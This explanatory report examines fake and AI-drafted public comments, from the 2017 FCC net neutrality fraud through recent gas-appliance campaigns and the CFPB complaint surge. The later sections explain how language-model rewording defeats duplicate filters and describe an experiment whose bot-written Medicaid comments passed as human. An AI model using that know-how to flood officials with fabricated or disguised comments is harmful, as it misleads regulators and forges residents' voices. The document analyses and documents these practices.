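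The comments' wording supplied some evidence. Fortune (2017) reported that Kao analysed the docket late that year with software that could process language as well as detect identical text. Kao found 1.3 million comments that a computer had generated from one template, swapping words to make each look like a separate opinion. This showed that the comments had a common origin and that someone had tried to hide it, but not that the signers had refused or never heard of the campaign. An organiser could have reworded a letter for 1.3 million willing supporters. The rest of Media Bridge's comments used a few prewritten statements, as an ordinary form-letter campaign would. On the other side, nearly 8 million comments, apparently the student's, all consisted of the same sentence.

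BuzzFeed News got further by asking where the names had come from. Its reporters worked in three steps:

1. They obtained the FCC's records of who had uploaded comments in bulk. These led from Kao's 1.3 million comments to Media Bridge.
2. They ran large samples of the uploaded email addresses through Have I Been Pwned, a website that records which addresses have appeared in data breaches. In a group of 1.9 million Media Bridge comments, 94 percent of the addresses belonged to victims of one breach, at a company called Modern Business Solutions.
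3. They compared Media Bridge's names with older dockets. About 100,000 people had supposedly commented in 2016 on a rule about cable boxes, and 99.9 percent of the same names and addresses turned up again in 2017 on net neutrality. This accounted for almost all of the remaining 6 percent.

Media Bridge objected that most Americans appear in some breached database, so a high match rate suggests that the people are real. This is a fair criticism of an earlier analysis by Fossett, which Pressman (2017) described. Fossett found almost 76 percent of the names from 1,000 suspicious filings in lists of hacked emails. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many names from an honest campaign would match.

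BuzzFeed News found that no other major bulk uploader's comments overlapped with the Modern Business Solutions breach by more than 50 percent. The details also matched too closely to be a coincidence. A spot check of 100 random comments found names and street addresses that matched the stolen records, including an address with underscores in place of spaces. A "Luke Skywalker" of Marietta, Georgia, who opposed net neutrality, was in the breach at the same address.

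The matches showed that the consents were almost certainly false, but not who in the chain had known. Finding that out took internal business records, which the Attorney General, unlike reporters, could demand. The office subpoenaed more than a dozen entities and obtained planning documents and emails. The FCC's own records also became key evidence, though Gizmodo reports that the agency's top lawyer had at first fought to withhold them from state investigators.

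### Settlements, and the same firms elsewhere

Six firms settled with New York in two rounds. The table takes the 2021 payments from MediaPost and the remaining figures from Insurance Journal (2023). The LCX payment includes $100,000 to the San Diego District Attorney's office, and Ifficient's includes $21,250 to Colorado.

| Firm | Year | Fake responses in the FCC campaign | Payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
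| Fluent | 2021 | about 4.8 million | $3,700,000 |
| React2Media | 2021 | about 329,000 | $550,000 |
| Opt-Intelligence | 2021 | more than 250,000 | $150,000 |
| LCX | 2023 | 1.5 million | $500,000 |
| Lead ID | 2023 | 1.5 million | $30,000 |
| Ifficient | 2023 | more than 840,000 | $85,000 |

The 2021 agreements also required the firms to reform how they run advocacy campaigns. Fluent said its settlement covered "legacy practices that occurred prior to late 2018", according to *US broadband industry funded fake net neutrality comments*. Lead ID's payment comes to 2 cents per fabricated response. The industry had spent about 49 cents per comment, although part of that went to other firms in the chain. A penalty this small is unlikely to deter other firms.

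Three of the lead generators had also worked on more than 100 other campaigns. Investigators found that fraud in such campaigns had produced more than a million fake comments in other rulemakings and over 3.5 million fake signatures on letters and petitions to legislators and officials. In 2017 and 2018, LCX alone fabricated the responses behind about 900,000 comments to the EPA and the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which oversees offshore drilling.

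State legislators caught two of LCX's campaigns without any data analysis. In February 2018, South Carolina lawmakers received a flood of emails about the sale of an energy company. Gary Simrill, the House majority leader, noticed a form letter in the name of a close friend, sent from an email address he didn't recognise. He phoned the friend, who said someone was impersonating him. In Texas, more than 17,000 letters urged legislators to subsidise private schooling. One representative received a letter in the name of his predecessor, who said it was fake. The representative then phoned dozens of other people named on his letters, and none of them recalled writing.

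LCX said the Texas letters came from people who had responded to its advertisements. Mary Cheney's consulting firm, which had hired LCX, said it had spot-checked the data and found nothing unusual. BuzzFeed News looked at the same data as a whole and found that Texans had apparently signed as often at 3 a.m. as at 3 p.m. A single signature at 3 a.m. is unremarkable, so checking records one at a time would probably never have revealed the problem. The nonprofit that organised the campaign said it had not known LCX existed until the allegations surfaced.

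### When the party that collects consent also certifies it

The fraud was too widespread for the broadband industry to have probably just been unlucky in its suppliers. LCX and Lead ID each independently fabricated 1.5 million responses, and investigators found that six lead generators in the campaign had engaged in fraud. In every case, the firm that was supposed to ask people for consent was also the client's only source of evidence that it had asked.

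Under that arrangement, asking people costs money and most say no, while copying a list costs almost nothing. The client also cannot tell whether the people listed agreed, because a name, an address and an email show only that the supplier has someone's details, which thousands of companies and at least one hacker may also have.

Adding firms to the chain makes it easier for the people at the top to deny knowledge, but it gives the official no more evidence. Century Strategies relied on its vendors' assurances, and the FCC received the names with no independent evidence. Each firm could truthfully say that someone else had vouched for the list, but every assurance came from a single claim by LCX.

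The problem also occurs outside petitioning. In 2023 the FTC, the federal consumer protection agency, accused Fluent of running a "consent farm" that used deceptive ads to collect people's details and their supposed consent to telemarketing calls. According to its complaint, telemarketers who bought the details cited that consent to justify robocalls or calls to people on the federal do-not-call list.

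The Attorney General recommended that advocacy groups make sure they have valid consent before they submit a message for someone, and that agencies hold those groups and their vendors more accountable. Neither measure will achieve much if a vendor's statement is still accepted as proof of consent.

Many honest campaigns certify their own supporters. An environmental group that emails its members has reason to be careful, because the members know the group and will complain if it misuses their names. The people on LCX's list had never heard of LCX, and most would never have thought to check an FCC docket for their names.

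Ana's message to the housing board depends on the same kind of trust. Only her assistant heard her speak, and it also tells the campaign platform that she wants to comment. The platform then tells the board that several thousand tenants agree. Unlike Ifficient, the assistant earns nothing per name, and it may have reported her faithfully, but the board would receive the same record if it had misreported her. To tell the difference, the board needs either something only Ana could have supplied, such as an authorisation record she approved herself, or a reply from Ana when someone contacts her.

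## Why did a letter tell an official anything, and what is left when it costs nothing?

Even if the housing board confirms that Ana approved her message, it still has to find out how much she cares about her rent and her hot water. Asking her may not settle it, because anyone who wants to win has a reason to exaggerate. Officials used to judge this partly by the effort people put into writing.

### Costly signals and cheap talk

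An act is a *costly signal* when the time, effort or money it takes is worthwhile for one kind of person but not for another. A letter is a costly signal if people who care a lot write it and people who hardly care don't bother. *Cheap talk* is a message that takes no time, effort or money to send, commits the sender to nothing, and can't be checked by the recipient.

In *A Theory of Intensity, Electoral Competition, and Costly Political Action*, Hill (2022) models an election in which candidates know which policy each voter prefers but not how strongly. Voters with strong feelings take costly political action, which in real life could mean writing letters or going to public meetings, to set themselves apart from voters with mild ones. In response, candidates sometimes side with an intense minority against a majority that doesn't care much.

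But some people will act however much effort it takes. In *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action*, Lohmann (1993) modelled a leader who watches the size of a protest movement while citizens hold private information about the policy. Some extremists protest regardless of what they know, to push the leader their way. Moderates who are nearly indifferent stay at home because protesting isn't worth the trouble. The leader therefore learns only from moderates who care enough to act on their information. She subtracts the extremists she expects from the turnout and changes policy if the remainder passes a threshold.

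*Informal Elections with Dispersed Information* (Ekmekci and Lauermann, 2024) studies protests and petitions in which each citizen has some information about which policy is better. Turnout can inform the policymaker even when taking part costs nothing, if the citizens' information is good and the policymaker wants roughly what they want. If the citizens and the policymaker want very different things, costs help by making participation more credible.

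Interest groups have long relied on this credibility. For *Outside Lobbying* (1998), Kollman interviewed more than ninety group leaders and policymakers about why groups mobilise the public to influence Congress. Kollman distinguishes an issue's popularity, which is what people think about it, from its salience, which is how much they care at the moment. Policymakers usually have a fair idea of popularity but are less sure about salience, so a group that can get constituents to write gives them useful information. However, a campaign can also make people care more. McKissick, reviewing *Outside Lobbying*, notes that salience in Kollman's formal model is fixed before the lobbying starts, which Kollman admits is unrealistic.

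### Two rules in a town of 10,000

Suppose a town of 10,000 people is considering a rule that would cost 1,000 residents $200 each and another 3,000 residents $5 each. The other 6,000 would lose nothing. One letter probably won't decide the matter, so suppose people write only if writing costs them less than a tenth of what they stand to lose, counting their time. Those who would lose $200 will then write if a letter costs them less than $20, and those who would lose $5 will write if it costs them less than 50 cents.

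If a letter costs $10 to write, only the 1,000 heavy losers write, so the council can tell whom the rule would hurt most. If a letter costs 30 cents, all 4,000 losers write. The council can still tell from the letters who is against the rule, but not who would lose $200 and who would lose $5.

This matters more when the council compares proposals. Suppose it compares the first rule (A) with another (B) that would cost 4,000 residents $5 each. Rule A would cost $215,000 in total, and rule B would cost $20,000.

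| Cost of a letter | Letters against rule A | Letters against rule B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $25 | 0 | 0 |
| $10 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 30 cents | 4,000 | 4,000 |

The count distinguishes the two rules only when writing costs between 50 cents and $20. They look the same at 30 cents, although one is more than ten times as harmful, and also at $25, because writing is then too expensive for anyone.

A *likelihood ratio* measures how much a piece of evidence should change an official's mind about a claim. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Multiplying the prior odds that the claim is true by this ratio gives the updated odds.

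Before any letter arrives, the odds that a particular resident is a heavy loser under rule A are 1 to 9. When letters cost 30 cents, every heavy loser writes, and so do 3,000 of the other 9,000 residents. Heavy losers are then three times as likely to write as the others, so the ratio is 3, and a letter raises the odds to 3 to 9, or a one in four probability. At $10, none of the other 9,000 write, so a letter shows that its sender is a heavy loser. Real people don't divide this neatly, but the ratio can still be high. If 60 percent of the heavy losers wrote and 2 percent of everyone else did, the ratio would be 30, and about 77 percent of the letters would come from heavy losers.

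Once an AI agent can write letters with almost no effort, the number of letters may have little to do with the residents. The 6,000 people who lose nothing under the one-tenth rule still have no reason to write, but an agent can send five letters for one resident as easily as one, or write for people who never asked it to. A vendor that invents writers, as the lead generators did in 2017, delivers however many letters the client orders. If the client orders 5,000 letters against whichever rule comes up, 5,000 letters are equally likely under A and B, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the council should ignore the count.

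Even before chatbots, online form letters let people send a message to an official with very little effort. A letter in a person's own words still took an evening, so officials could reasonably treat it as a sign that the writer cared. AI has now made that kind of letter easy to produce too.

### Effort also measured spare time and education

The town example assumes that writing a letter is equally hard for everyone. In practice it is much easier for a retired lawyer than for a cleaner who has two jobs and speaks the official language poorly. If writing takes $40 worth of time and trouble for half of the heavy losers, they stay silent, and the council hears from 500 people instead of 1,000. Someone with only $5 at stake who enjoys writing to the council will still write. A letter therefore reflects both how much the writer cares and how easily they write.

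So cheaper writing can make the count more accurate. Suppose AI drafting cuts the cost to $1 for everybody. All 1,000 heavy losers now write, including the 500 who were shut out before, while the light losers still don't, because $1 is more than they will put up with. The count becomes less accurate only when the cost falls below 50 cents and the light losers start writing too. An official can't observe these thresholds, but the example shows that making letters hard to write isn't a good aim in itself.

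There is good evidence that the effort of dealing with government keeps people away. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) cite research showing that fees and difficult procedures disproportionately deter poorer and less digitally literate people. They also cite a study in Boston, where reports to the city rose by 33 percent after the city introduced an app for requesting services. They collected 84 cases, across 11 jurisdictions, in which officials or reputable outside sources attributed a surge in demand on a government service to AI. Most involved ordinary people acting in good faith. Their method can't show how much of each surge AI caused, or whether the new users had previously been excluded.

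Experiments on job applications support the argument more directly. Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2025), in *Algorithmic writing assistance on jobseekers' resumes increases hires*, ran a field experiment with nearly half a million jobseekers and found that those who got help with the writing in their résumés were 8 percent more likely to be hired. Employers were no less satisfied with these workers, according to Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, though we would expect them to be disappointed if good writing had been their main evidence of ability. Cui, Dias and Ye also note that the writing tool was not generative AI. Applicants still supplied the content of their résumés, so the help was closer to correcting a petitioner's grammar than to writing the petition.

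Evidence from petitioning itself is less encouraging. In 2023 the petition website Change.org added a tool that drafts a petition from a short description of the cause. The tool reached the US, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before Australia, so *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) could use Australia as a comparison. It estimates that over half of the petitions written with access to the tool were AI-generated, yet participation on the site stayed constant. This evidence covers only eleven weeks on one site, which already attracted people willing to start a petition. People who struggle with a 40-page planning notice might respond differently.

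The objection seems right about the old system. Officials who relied on the effort behind a letter undercounted people with little time or education, and nobody should want to return to that. But making it easier for those people to write doesn't help an official identify which of the new letters come from people with $200 at stake.

### What happened when job applications became cheap

Nobody appears to have measured how much officials trusted individually written letters before and after language models. The closest detailed evidence comes from Freelancer.com, a website where employers post small jobs and workers apply with a price and a short written proposal.

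Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, analysed about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, with 2.7 million applications. They proceeded as follows:

1. They split the data at the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.
2. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal was tailored to the job, on a scale from 0 to 18. For the later period they scored only a sample.
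3. They measured effort as the time between a worker first opening the job post and applying. Before ChatGPT this averaged about a minute and a half.
4. They estimated how much a better-tailored proposal improved a worker's chances, and expressed it as the price cut that would have had the same effect.

Before ChatGPT, raising the tailoring score by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between proposals) helped a worker as much as bidding $25.67 less. After March 2024, the same increase helped only as much as bidding $14.85 less.

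The fall happened because employers could no longer identify conscientious workers from their proposals, and this is the finding most relevant to petitioning. Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on a proposal wrote a more tailored one and were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. In April 2023 the site introduced its own AI writing tool. Proposals written with it averaged 11.88 on the tailoring scale, against 5.16 for proposals before ChatGPT, and among them more effort went with lower scores. Effort still predicted a five-star rating, but tailoring no longer did.

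The proposals' scores varied more than before, but the variation was no longer informative. An official who receives 5,000 differently worded letters could likewise be misled if she takes their variety as evidence that 5,000 people made an effort.

Cui and colleagues studied the launch of the site's tool more closely, using 5.8 million bids on jobs that involved internet marketing or PHP, a programming language for websites. The correlation between tailoring a letter and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52 percent. The fall began in the first month. It also affected letters written without the tool, because employers couldn't tell them apart from AI-written ones.

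Employers relied more on evidence that was harder to produce on demand. The correlation between replies and workers' reputation scores, which summarise their past work on the site, rose by 22 percent. This may favour established workers over newcomers. The tool improved weaker writers' tailoring the most, as the access argument predicts, but a well-tailored letter now helped them less.

The harm to the market as a whole is less certain. Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which written applications carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often, but filled only 1.5 percent fewer jobs overall. Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring, job completion or wages after the actual launch. The two findings are compatible, because total hiring can stay level while less able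 workers replace more able ones.

### How far hiring resembles petitioning

An employer reads a proposal mainly to judge the applicant's ability. An official doesn't need Ana to be a good writer, and can check a calculation in her letter no matter who drafted it. The Freelancer.com results therefore apply mostly to letters as evidence of how much the sender cares, and much less to letters as sources of facts or arguments.

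Another experiment, in which employers wrote the text, came closer to testing that. Wiles and Horton (2025), in *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, randomly offered some employers on an online labour market an AI-written first draft of their job post. These employers spent 44 percent less time writing and were 19 percent more likely to post a job, but the number of successful matches didn't rise. The extra posts came from employers who were less intent on hiring. *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts*, from MIT Sloan, reports that posts written with AI were 15 percent less likely to lead to a hire. Jobseekers had been reading a long, detailed post as a sign that the employer was serious, and AI let casual employers produce one too, just as the town's light losers write once a letter costs 30 cents.

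Two differences suggest that petitioning could suffer more than hiring. A worker who gets the job keeps the pay, but a petitioner shares the benefits of a better rule with everyone else affected, including those who didn't write. People will therefore put only a little effort into petitioning, and even a modest drop in the effort required could bring in many who care little. Employers also find out whether they chose well, and in the study by Cui and colleagues, experienced employers adjusted the most to AI-written letters. Officials seldom learn whether the people behind the letters cared as much as they seemed to, so they might go on trusting the letters for longer.

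But officials never relied on effort as heavily as these employers did. Agencies already say they don't count comments as votes, and legislators have elections and polls to go by. The loss is probably greatest for bodies like Ana's housing board, where there may be no poll and a few dozen thoughtful letters could once have swayed a member.

### What can still inform an official

A message that takes no money or effort to send can still be informative when the sender has little to gain from lying. Horton, Johari and Kircher ran an experiment in which employers on a hiring site stated their preferences about workers for free, and jobseekers saw only some employers' statements. Jobseekers used these to apply to suitable employers, and the matches improved. The employers had little reason to lie, since a false answer would attract the wrong applicants. Ana also has little reason to lie if the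 board asks which week would be worst for losing her hot water, but she has much more reason to exaggerate if it asks how strongly she objects. So a message like this can be informative about someone's circumstances, and even about which side they take, when it is a poor guide to how strongly they feel.

A message with no argument in it can also be useful if it cost something to send. Rasmusen (1993) suggests that people send such messages hoping that the politician will study the issue and agree with them. This gives officials some reason to investigate when they receive many letters. But the reasoning depends on the cost, because if letters are free, people who expect an investigation to go against them can send just as many.

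Officials could make messages costly again by charging a fee. Wiles proposed charging employers ten cents or a dollar to use the AI tool, to deter those with no real interest in hiring. In the town example, a $1 fee per letter would perfectly separate the residents who stand to lose a lot from those who stand to lose little. But a dollar means more to a poor resident than to a rich one, so a fee partly measures wealth. Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests after a wave of AI-written ones. Schmitz and colleagues expect measures like this to work and to spread, because governments can introduce them quickly, but they warn about unequal access.

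Attending a meeting in person still takes time and effort, and software can't do it. A hundred residents in a council chamber have each given up an evening. But a meeting has a fixed time and place, while people can write a letter at home whenever they have time. Meetings are therefore especially hard for shift workers, carers and disabled people to attend, and relying on them brings back the old exclusion in a stronger form. Attending can also take so much effort that even the people who would lose heavily stay away, as they did when a letter cost $25.

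Follow-up questions are easier for people with little time. The board could ask Ana whether she could manage three days without hot water, or whether she would accept a small rent rise in return for lower heating bills. A person with a real stake can usually answer quickly from her own life, while someone who clicked on a campaign link may not reply. An answer shows that Ana took some trouble only if she gives it herself. If her assistant replies from what it knows about her, the board may still learn useful facts.

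Instead of charging money, a council could give each resident a limited number of messages, perhaps six a year, that it promises to weigh as priorities. Using one on heat pumps would leave five for everything else. Hill mentions two voting systems built on this idea. With *storable votes*, committee members can skip a vote they care little about and cast extra votes on another issue later. With *quadratic voting*, casting *n* votes on one issue uses *n*² credits, so each extra vote takes more credits than the last. Someone with 100 credits could cast ten votes on one issue or five on each of four.

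Freelancer.com already rations messages. When it launched its writing tool, free members could make 6 bids a month, members paying $4.99 could make 50, and those paying $8.95 could make 100. Selling larger allowances favors people with more money, which a council could avoid by giving everyone the same number. The council would also need to know that each person had only one account, and a ration would reveal little about a resident who cares about only one issue. For most people, though, it would show their priorities. If Ana used one of her six messages on hot water, the board would learn that she ranked it above other things she might have raised that year, provided that she, not her assistant, made the choice.

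## How are AI tools petitioning now, and can the text give them away?

News reports about "AI-generated comments" often merge three things that can happen separately. A person may get drafting help from an AI assistant, as Ana did. Software may send messages automatically, whoever wrote them. And someone may sign a person's name to a message without permission. The first two can be honest, and the third doesn't require AI, as the Charlottesville letters showed.

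### Twenty thousand emails about gas heaters

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for about 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted on rules much like the one before Ana's housing board. According to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, manufacturers would have paid a fee on each gas heater they sold and worked towards sales targets for heat pumps, starting at 30 percent in 2027. The board rejected the rules 7 to 5. It then agreed, 7 to 4, to look at weaker options, according to Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances*.

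Before the vote, the district received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, compared with the fewer than ten comments its agenda items usually attract. A Los Angeles Times investigation, reprinted by GovTech as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, used public records to trace the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertises itself as an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". CiviClick had been hired by Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant and partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the local gas utility. Klink did not answer the newspaper's questions about who paid for the campaign.

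CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, denies that the company used AI in this campaign, though it sells AI tools for personalising messages. He says it contacted more than half a million people from its database of advocates. If every email came from a different person, about one in 25 of those contacted took part. A Sierra Club campaigner told Takemura that the denial was hard to believe, but nobody seems to have produced evidence against it. The Los Angeles Times wrote that it was not clear how the campaign had used AI, so GovTech's headline goes further than the article.

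Some evidence suggests that the campaign used people's names without consent. District staff contacted a sample of the senders, and three of the five who replied knew nothing about the emails. Staff also found an email thanking the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that the officer's own agency had drafted. Several messages under different names came from a single CiviClick address, which shows that the platform sent them, but an honest campaign might send its supporters' messages the same way.

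The emails could have been decisive, since two members voting differently would have reversed the outcome, but nobody has shown that they were. Klink said they made "a massive difference", but Klink also has campaigns to sell. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. The board also faced other pressure against the rules. By Klink's count, almost 40 local governments opposed them, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge them in court. Two board members who opposed the rules credited the public, writing in *The People finally win with latest AQMD ruling* (Orange County Board of Supervisors) that more than 250 people spoke against the rules. The Los Angeles Times reported that about 250 people in total joined the meeting to comment, including some supporters.

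CiviClick faces similar questions in North Carolina, where two county commissioners replied to constituents who had apparently emailed in support of a gas pipeline. The constituents did not know what the commissioners were talking about.

### Eighty-five letters in the Bay Area

Further north, the Bay Area Air District has been considering when to enforce a rule that would phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes. Board members received emails asking for more study of the economic effects. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, reports that a software company that uses AI sent at least 85 of these emails, and that the Bay Area Council, a business group, paid the company. In spring 2026 the district's staff recommended delaying the rule by a year.

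Sierra Club's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents' Identities* (2026) attributes the figure of 85 to a watchdog group's public records request. The Sierra Club supports the rule, but it relies here on the San Francisco Chronicle, which confirmed that at least ten of the emails used the names of people who had not consented. One of them, Anthony Clewis of San Pablo, told the newspaper, "This was forged."

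The evidence of misused names is firmer here than for South Coast. At least 12 percent of a known set of emails were sent without the named person's consent, and the true share could be much higher, because no one has reported whether the other 75 people consented. Green goes further than this evidence and writes that concerned locals did not write and send the letters.

The evidence that AI wrote the emails is weak. The platform, Speak4, advertises AI features, but Takemura says only that fraudulent comments like these "may or may not have been AI-generated". The headline about Chevron may also mislead. The oil company is a member of the Council and gave it about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026, but that was after the Chronicle had exposed the emails in March, so the timing doesn't suggest that the donation paid for them.

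The emails went to board members rather than a public docket, so Clewis could not have searched for his own name as people did in 2017.

### Ohio's untraceable neighbours

The Ohio Power Siting Board, which decides whether developers may build large energy projects in the state, received comments on an application for Crossroads Solar, a 94-megawatt solar farm. Reporters from Canary Media, whose story WYSU (2026) carried, looked up the names on 34 suspicious comments in online directories of voters and residents. All 34 comments opposed the project. One, signed Mike Mercer, read "REAL PEOPLE THAT LIVE HERE DO NOT WANT THE SOLAR SCAM!"

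The reporters could match only one of the 34 names to the town listed with it, and their email to that person bounced. Directories miss many people, but 33 missing names out of 34 are hard to explain if the commenters were real.

The board refused the solar farm's permit. Kowalski's *Ohio blocks big solar farm, despite apparently fake public comments* reports that the board found the project "fails to serve the public interest", although it met every other legal requirement. The regulators acknowledged the suspicious comments but said they were deferring to opposition from local governments. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) reports that regulators have done little about the wider problem of fake comments.

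Nothing about this case requires AI. One person could type 34 comments in an afternoon.

### Six million complaints

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, collects complaints about banks, lenders and credit bureaus and passes them to the companies for a response. People who complain usually want a remedy for themselves rather than a change of policy. But the CFPB also uses the complaints to learn where consumers are being harmed and what to investigate, so filing a complaint is one way to be represented.

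CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) lists 1.66 million complaints in 2023, 3.19 million in 2024 and 6.64 million in 2025. Nearly nine in ten of the 2025 complaints were about credit reports. The CFPB blames social media advice and credit repair firms, which charge people to get bad entries removed from their records. It adds that language models and AI agents "only further complicate this area". American Banker's *CFPB complaints skyrocket amid efforts to defund, cut staff* also points to a scam that spread on TikTok.

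The best estimate of how much AI is used to write complaints comes from *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025), which analysed 687,241 complaints from January 2022 to August 2024. It compared word frequencies in the complaints with those in human and machine writing, and estimated that a language model had helped with about 18 percent of the text by the end of the period. This method gives a share for the whole collection but does not identify which complaints used AI.

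A later study suggests that plain copying was a bigger part of the flood. In *How the CFPB Complaint Database Was Overrun*, the fraud analyst Frank McKenna (2026) compared 3.8 million published complaint texts with each other, using an AI model to prepare the results. Of those received in 2025, 59.3 percent matched another complaint word for word. AI may have written some of the originals. McKenna thinks it wrote a florid letter about identity theft ("a sudden jolt shattered the tranquility") that people filed 5,097 times. And 103 of the texts still contain a chatbot's opening line, such as "Sure, I can help you with that."

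Companies closed 45.8 percent of the widely shared template letters with non-monetary relief, such as a corrected record, compared with 20.6 percent of the rest. This suggests that copying works, which would explain its popularity, but the template letters were aimed mostly at credit bureaus, which may grant this kind of relief more often. The non-monetary relief category is also unreliable, because the CFPB found that companies had interpreted it inconsistently, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Announces Major Overhaul of Consumer Complaint System* (2026).

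The number of people who had not agreed to the complaints in their names is harder to determine. In 2025 companies returned about 63,200 complaints, roughly 1 percent of those the CFPB had sent them, because they believed an unauthorised third party was involved. One credit bureau made more than 60 percent of these returns, so the figure partly reflects that company's policy.

The table sets out what the evidence supports for each of the three activities.

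| Case | AI drafting | Sending by a platform or software | Names used without consent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South Coast | Not shown, and the company denies it | Yes, through CiviClick | Three people said they knew nothing of their emails |
| Bay Area | Not shown | Yes, through Speak4 | At least 10 of 85 |
| Ohio | Not shown | Not shown | 33 of 34 names untraceable, so probably invented |
| Consumer complaints | Yes, about 18 percent of text by August 2024 | Strong signs, such as unfilled template fields | Some, but no reliable count |

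The only case with good evidence of AI drafting is therefore the one with the least evidence about consent.

### Who gains from a machine that drafts

So far people seem to use AI mainly for the writing. In 87 percent of the 84 surges that Schmitz and colleagues collected, AI made sophisticated text easy to produce, and people almost always handled the rest of the process themselves. The researchers saw no sign of agents navigating government websites on their own. They may have missed some, because officials recognise AI mostly by its prose, and an agent ticking boxes on a form looks just like a person doing so.

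Services that send objections automatically are starting to appear. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* describes a British service that lets someone register an objection to housing projects once, then submits it against every project under review. Each objection comes from a real, willing person, but she may never have heard of most of the projects.

The case for AI drafting rests on what it saves people. Schmitz and colleagues use a standard division of the burdens of dealing with government:

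- *Learning costs* are the effort of finding out what the rules are and whether they affect you. A chatbot can turn a long planning notice into a page of plain language.
- *Compliance costs* are the work of filling in forms, writing in the expected style and meeting deadlines.
- *Psychological costs* are the stress of repeated contact with officials, including having to explain the same problem again and again.

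A little evidence suggests that people with less schooling, whom these burdens deter most, do use AI help. In the complaints study, an estimated 19.9 percent of text was AI-assisted in areas with lower levels of education, compared with 17.4 percent in areas with higher levels. These figures compare areas, so they can't show who within each area was using AI.

It is unclear whether AI help gets people what they want. *The New Pro Se* (2026) studied complaints filed without a lawyer in American federal courts. Among complaints written from scratch, those it flagged as AI-written had a median citation density of 6.01, compared with 3.98 for complaints from before AI. On standard court forms, the flagged complaints cited less law than the others, perhaps because forms leave less room for citations meant to impress. More citations don't make a claim stronger, and Schmitz and colleagues found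 no evidence that the extra claims now reaching Germany's social courts are more likely to succeed.

Even so, an official who makes it harder to submit AI-drafted messages will turn away some people who had no way to take part before. National Mortgage News' *Experts weigh whether CFPB database tweaks help or hurt* reports that when the CFPB added pages of warnings to its complaint form, critics feared the warnings would deter older and poorer people with legitimate complaints.

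### How rewording defeats de-duplication

Officials who don't want to turn people away might hope to tell from the wording which messages have no real person behind them. The first tool for this was de-duplication, which depends on campaigns reusing text.

The software typically cuts each comment into short overlapping runs of words and measures how many runs two comments share. For example, the sentence "I cannot afford higher rent this winter" contains six pairs of neighbouring words. If another tenant writes "this year" instead of "this winter", the two sentences share five pairs out of seven different ones, a similarity of 71 percent, and the software can group them. If a language model rewrites the sentence as "A rent rise would be beyond my means before spring", the new version makes the same point but shares no pairs with the original.

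Software can still detect light rewording. McKenna's software grouped texts that were at least 82 percent similar, and found one group of 9,617 letters, of which 9,345 had unique wording. McKenna concludes that a program had rewritten a single letter thousands of times to get past duplicate filters, although some of the variation may come from each customer's list of accounts. The 1.3 million comments with swapped words in the 2017 FCC docket were also similar enough to detect. A model that writes each letter from scratch could produce letters with less in common.

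Newer software can group comments by meaning, and would put both sentences about rent together. This lets an official read each argument once, but it doesn't show whether the words came from a single source, as matching text used to. Four hundred tenants who can't afford a rent rise will say much the same thing without any organiser, and software that groups by meaning can't distinguish their comments from 400 differently worded letters ordered by one campaign. Brookings warned early on that agencies might respond by assuming any comment could be fake and discounting them all.

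### Two tests from before ChatGPT

Researchers had shown that officials would struggle with machine-written messages well before most people had used a chatbot. In 2019 Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, published *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions*. Idaho had asked the federal government for permission to change its Medicaid programme, which pays for health care for people on low incomes, and the government had invited comments. Weiss proceeded as follows:

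1. He trained GPT-2, an early language model, on comments that people had already written about Medicaid.
2. He had a program submit the results to the federal website, and stopped at 1,001 comments. They then made up 55 percent of the 1,810 comments on the proposal.
3. He told the government what he had done and withdrew them, so that they could not affect the decision.
4. He asked people to sort a sample of machine-written and human comments. They did no better than if they had guessed.

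In *The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation* (2023), Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether state legislators answer AI-written emails less often than human-written ones. In 2020 they sent more than 32,000 emails to over 7,000 legislators on six issues, including guns, health care and schools. People wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3 wrote the others. On three issues, the legislators' offices answered both kinds about equally often. On the other three, they answered the GPT-3 emails less often, but only by about 2 percentage points on average.

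A reply shows only that someone in the office thought the email deserved one, not that it changed the legislator's mind. The human-written emails were also part of the experiment, so no real constituent had sent those either. An office with a perfect AI detector would have set aside the AI-written half of the false letters and answered the rest.

Weiss had to train a model himself, but anyone can now get a comment from a chatbot with a one-sentence request, and reverse its position with another. Websites have added defences. Regulations.gov uses a *CAPTCHA*, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software, and Brookings reported that the site limits bulk submissions to 500 an hour. At that rate, a campaign as large as CiviClick's would take 40 hours, which fits easily within a 60-day comment period. CAPTCHAs also no longer reliably distinguish people from software, according to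 Schmitz and colleagues.

### AI detectors have improved

An *AI detector* is software that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. Many early detectors measured how predictable each word was, because language models tend to choose likely words. People writing in a second language also tend to choose likely words, because they often have a smaller vocabulary.

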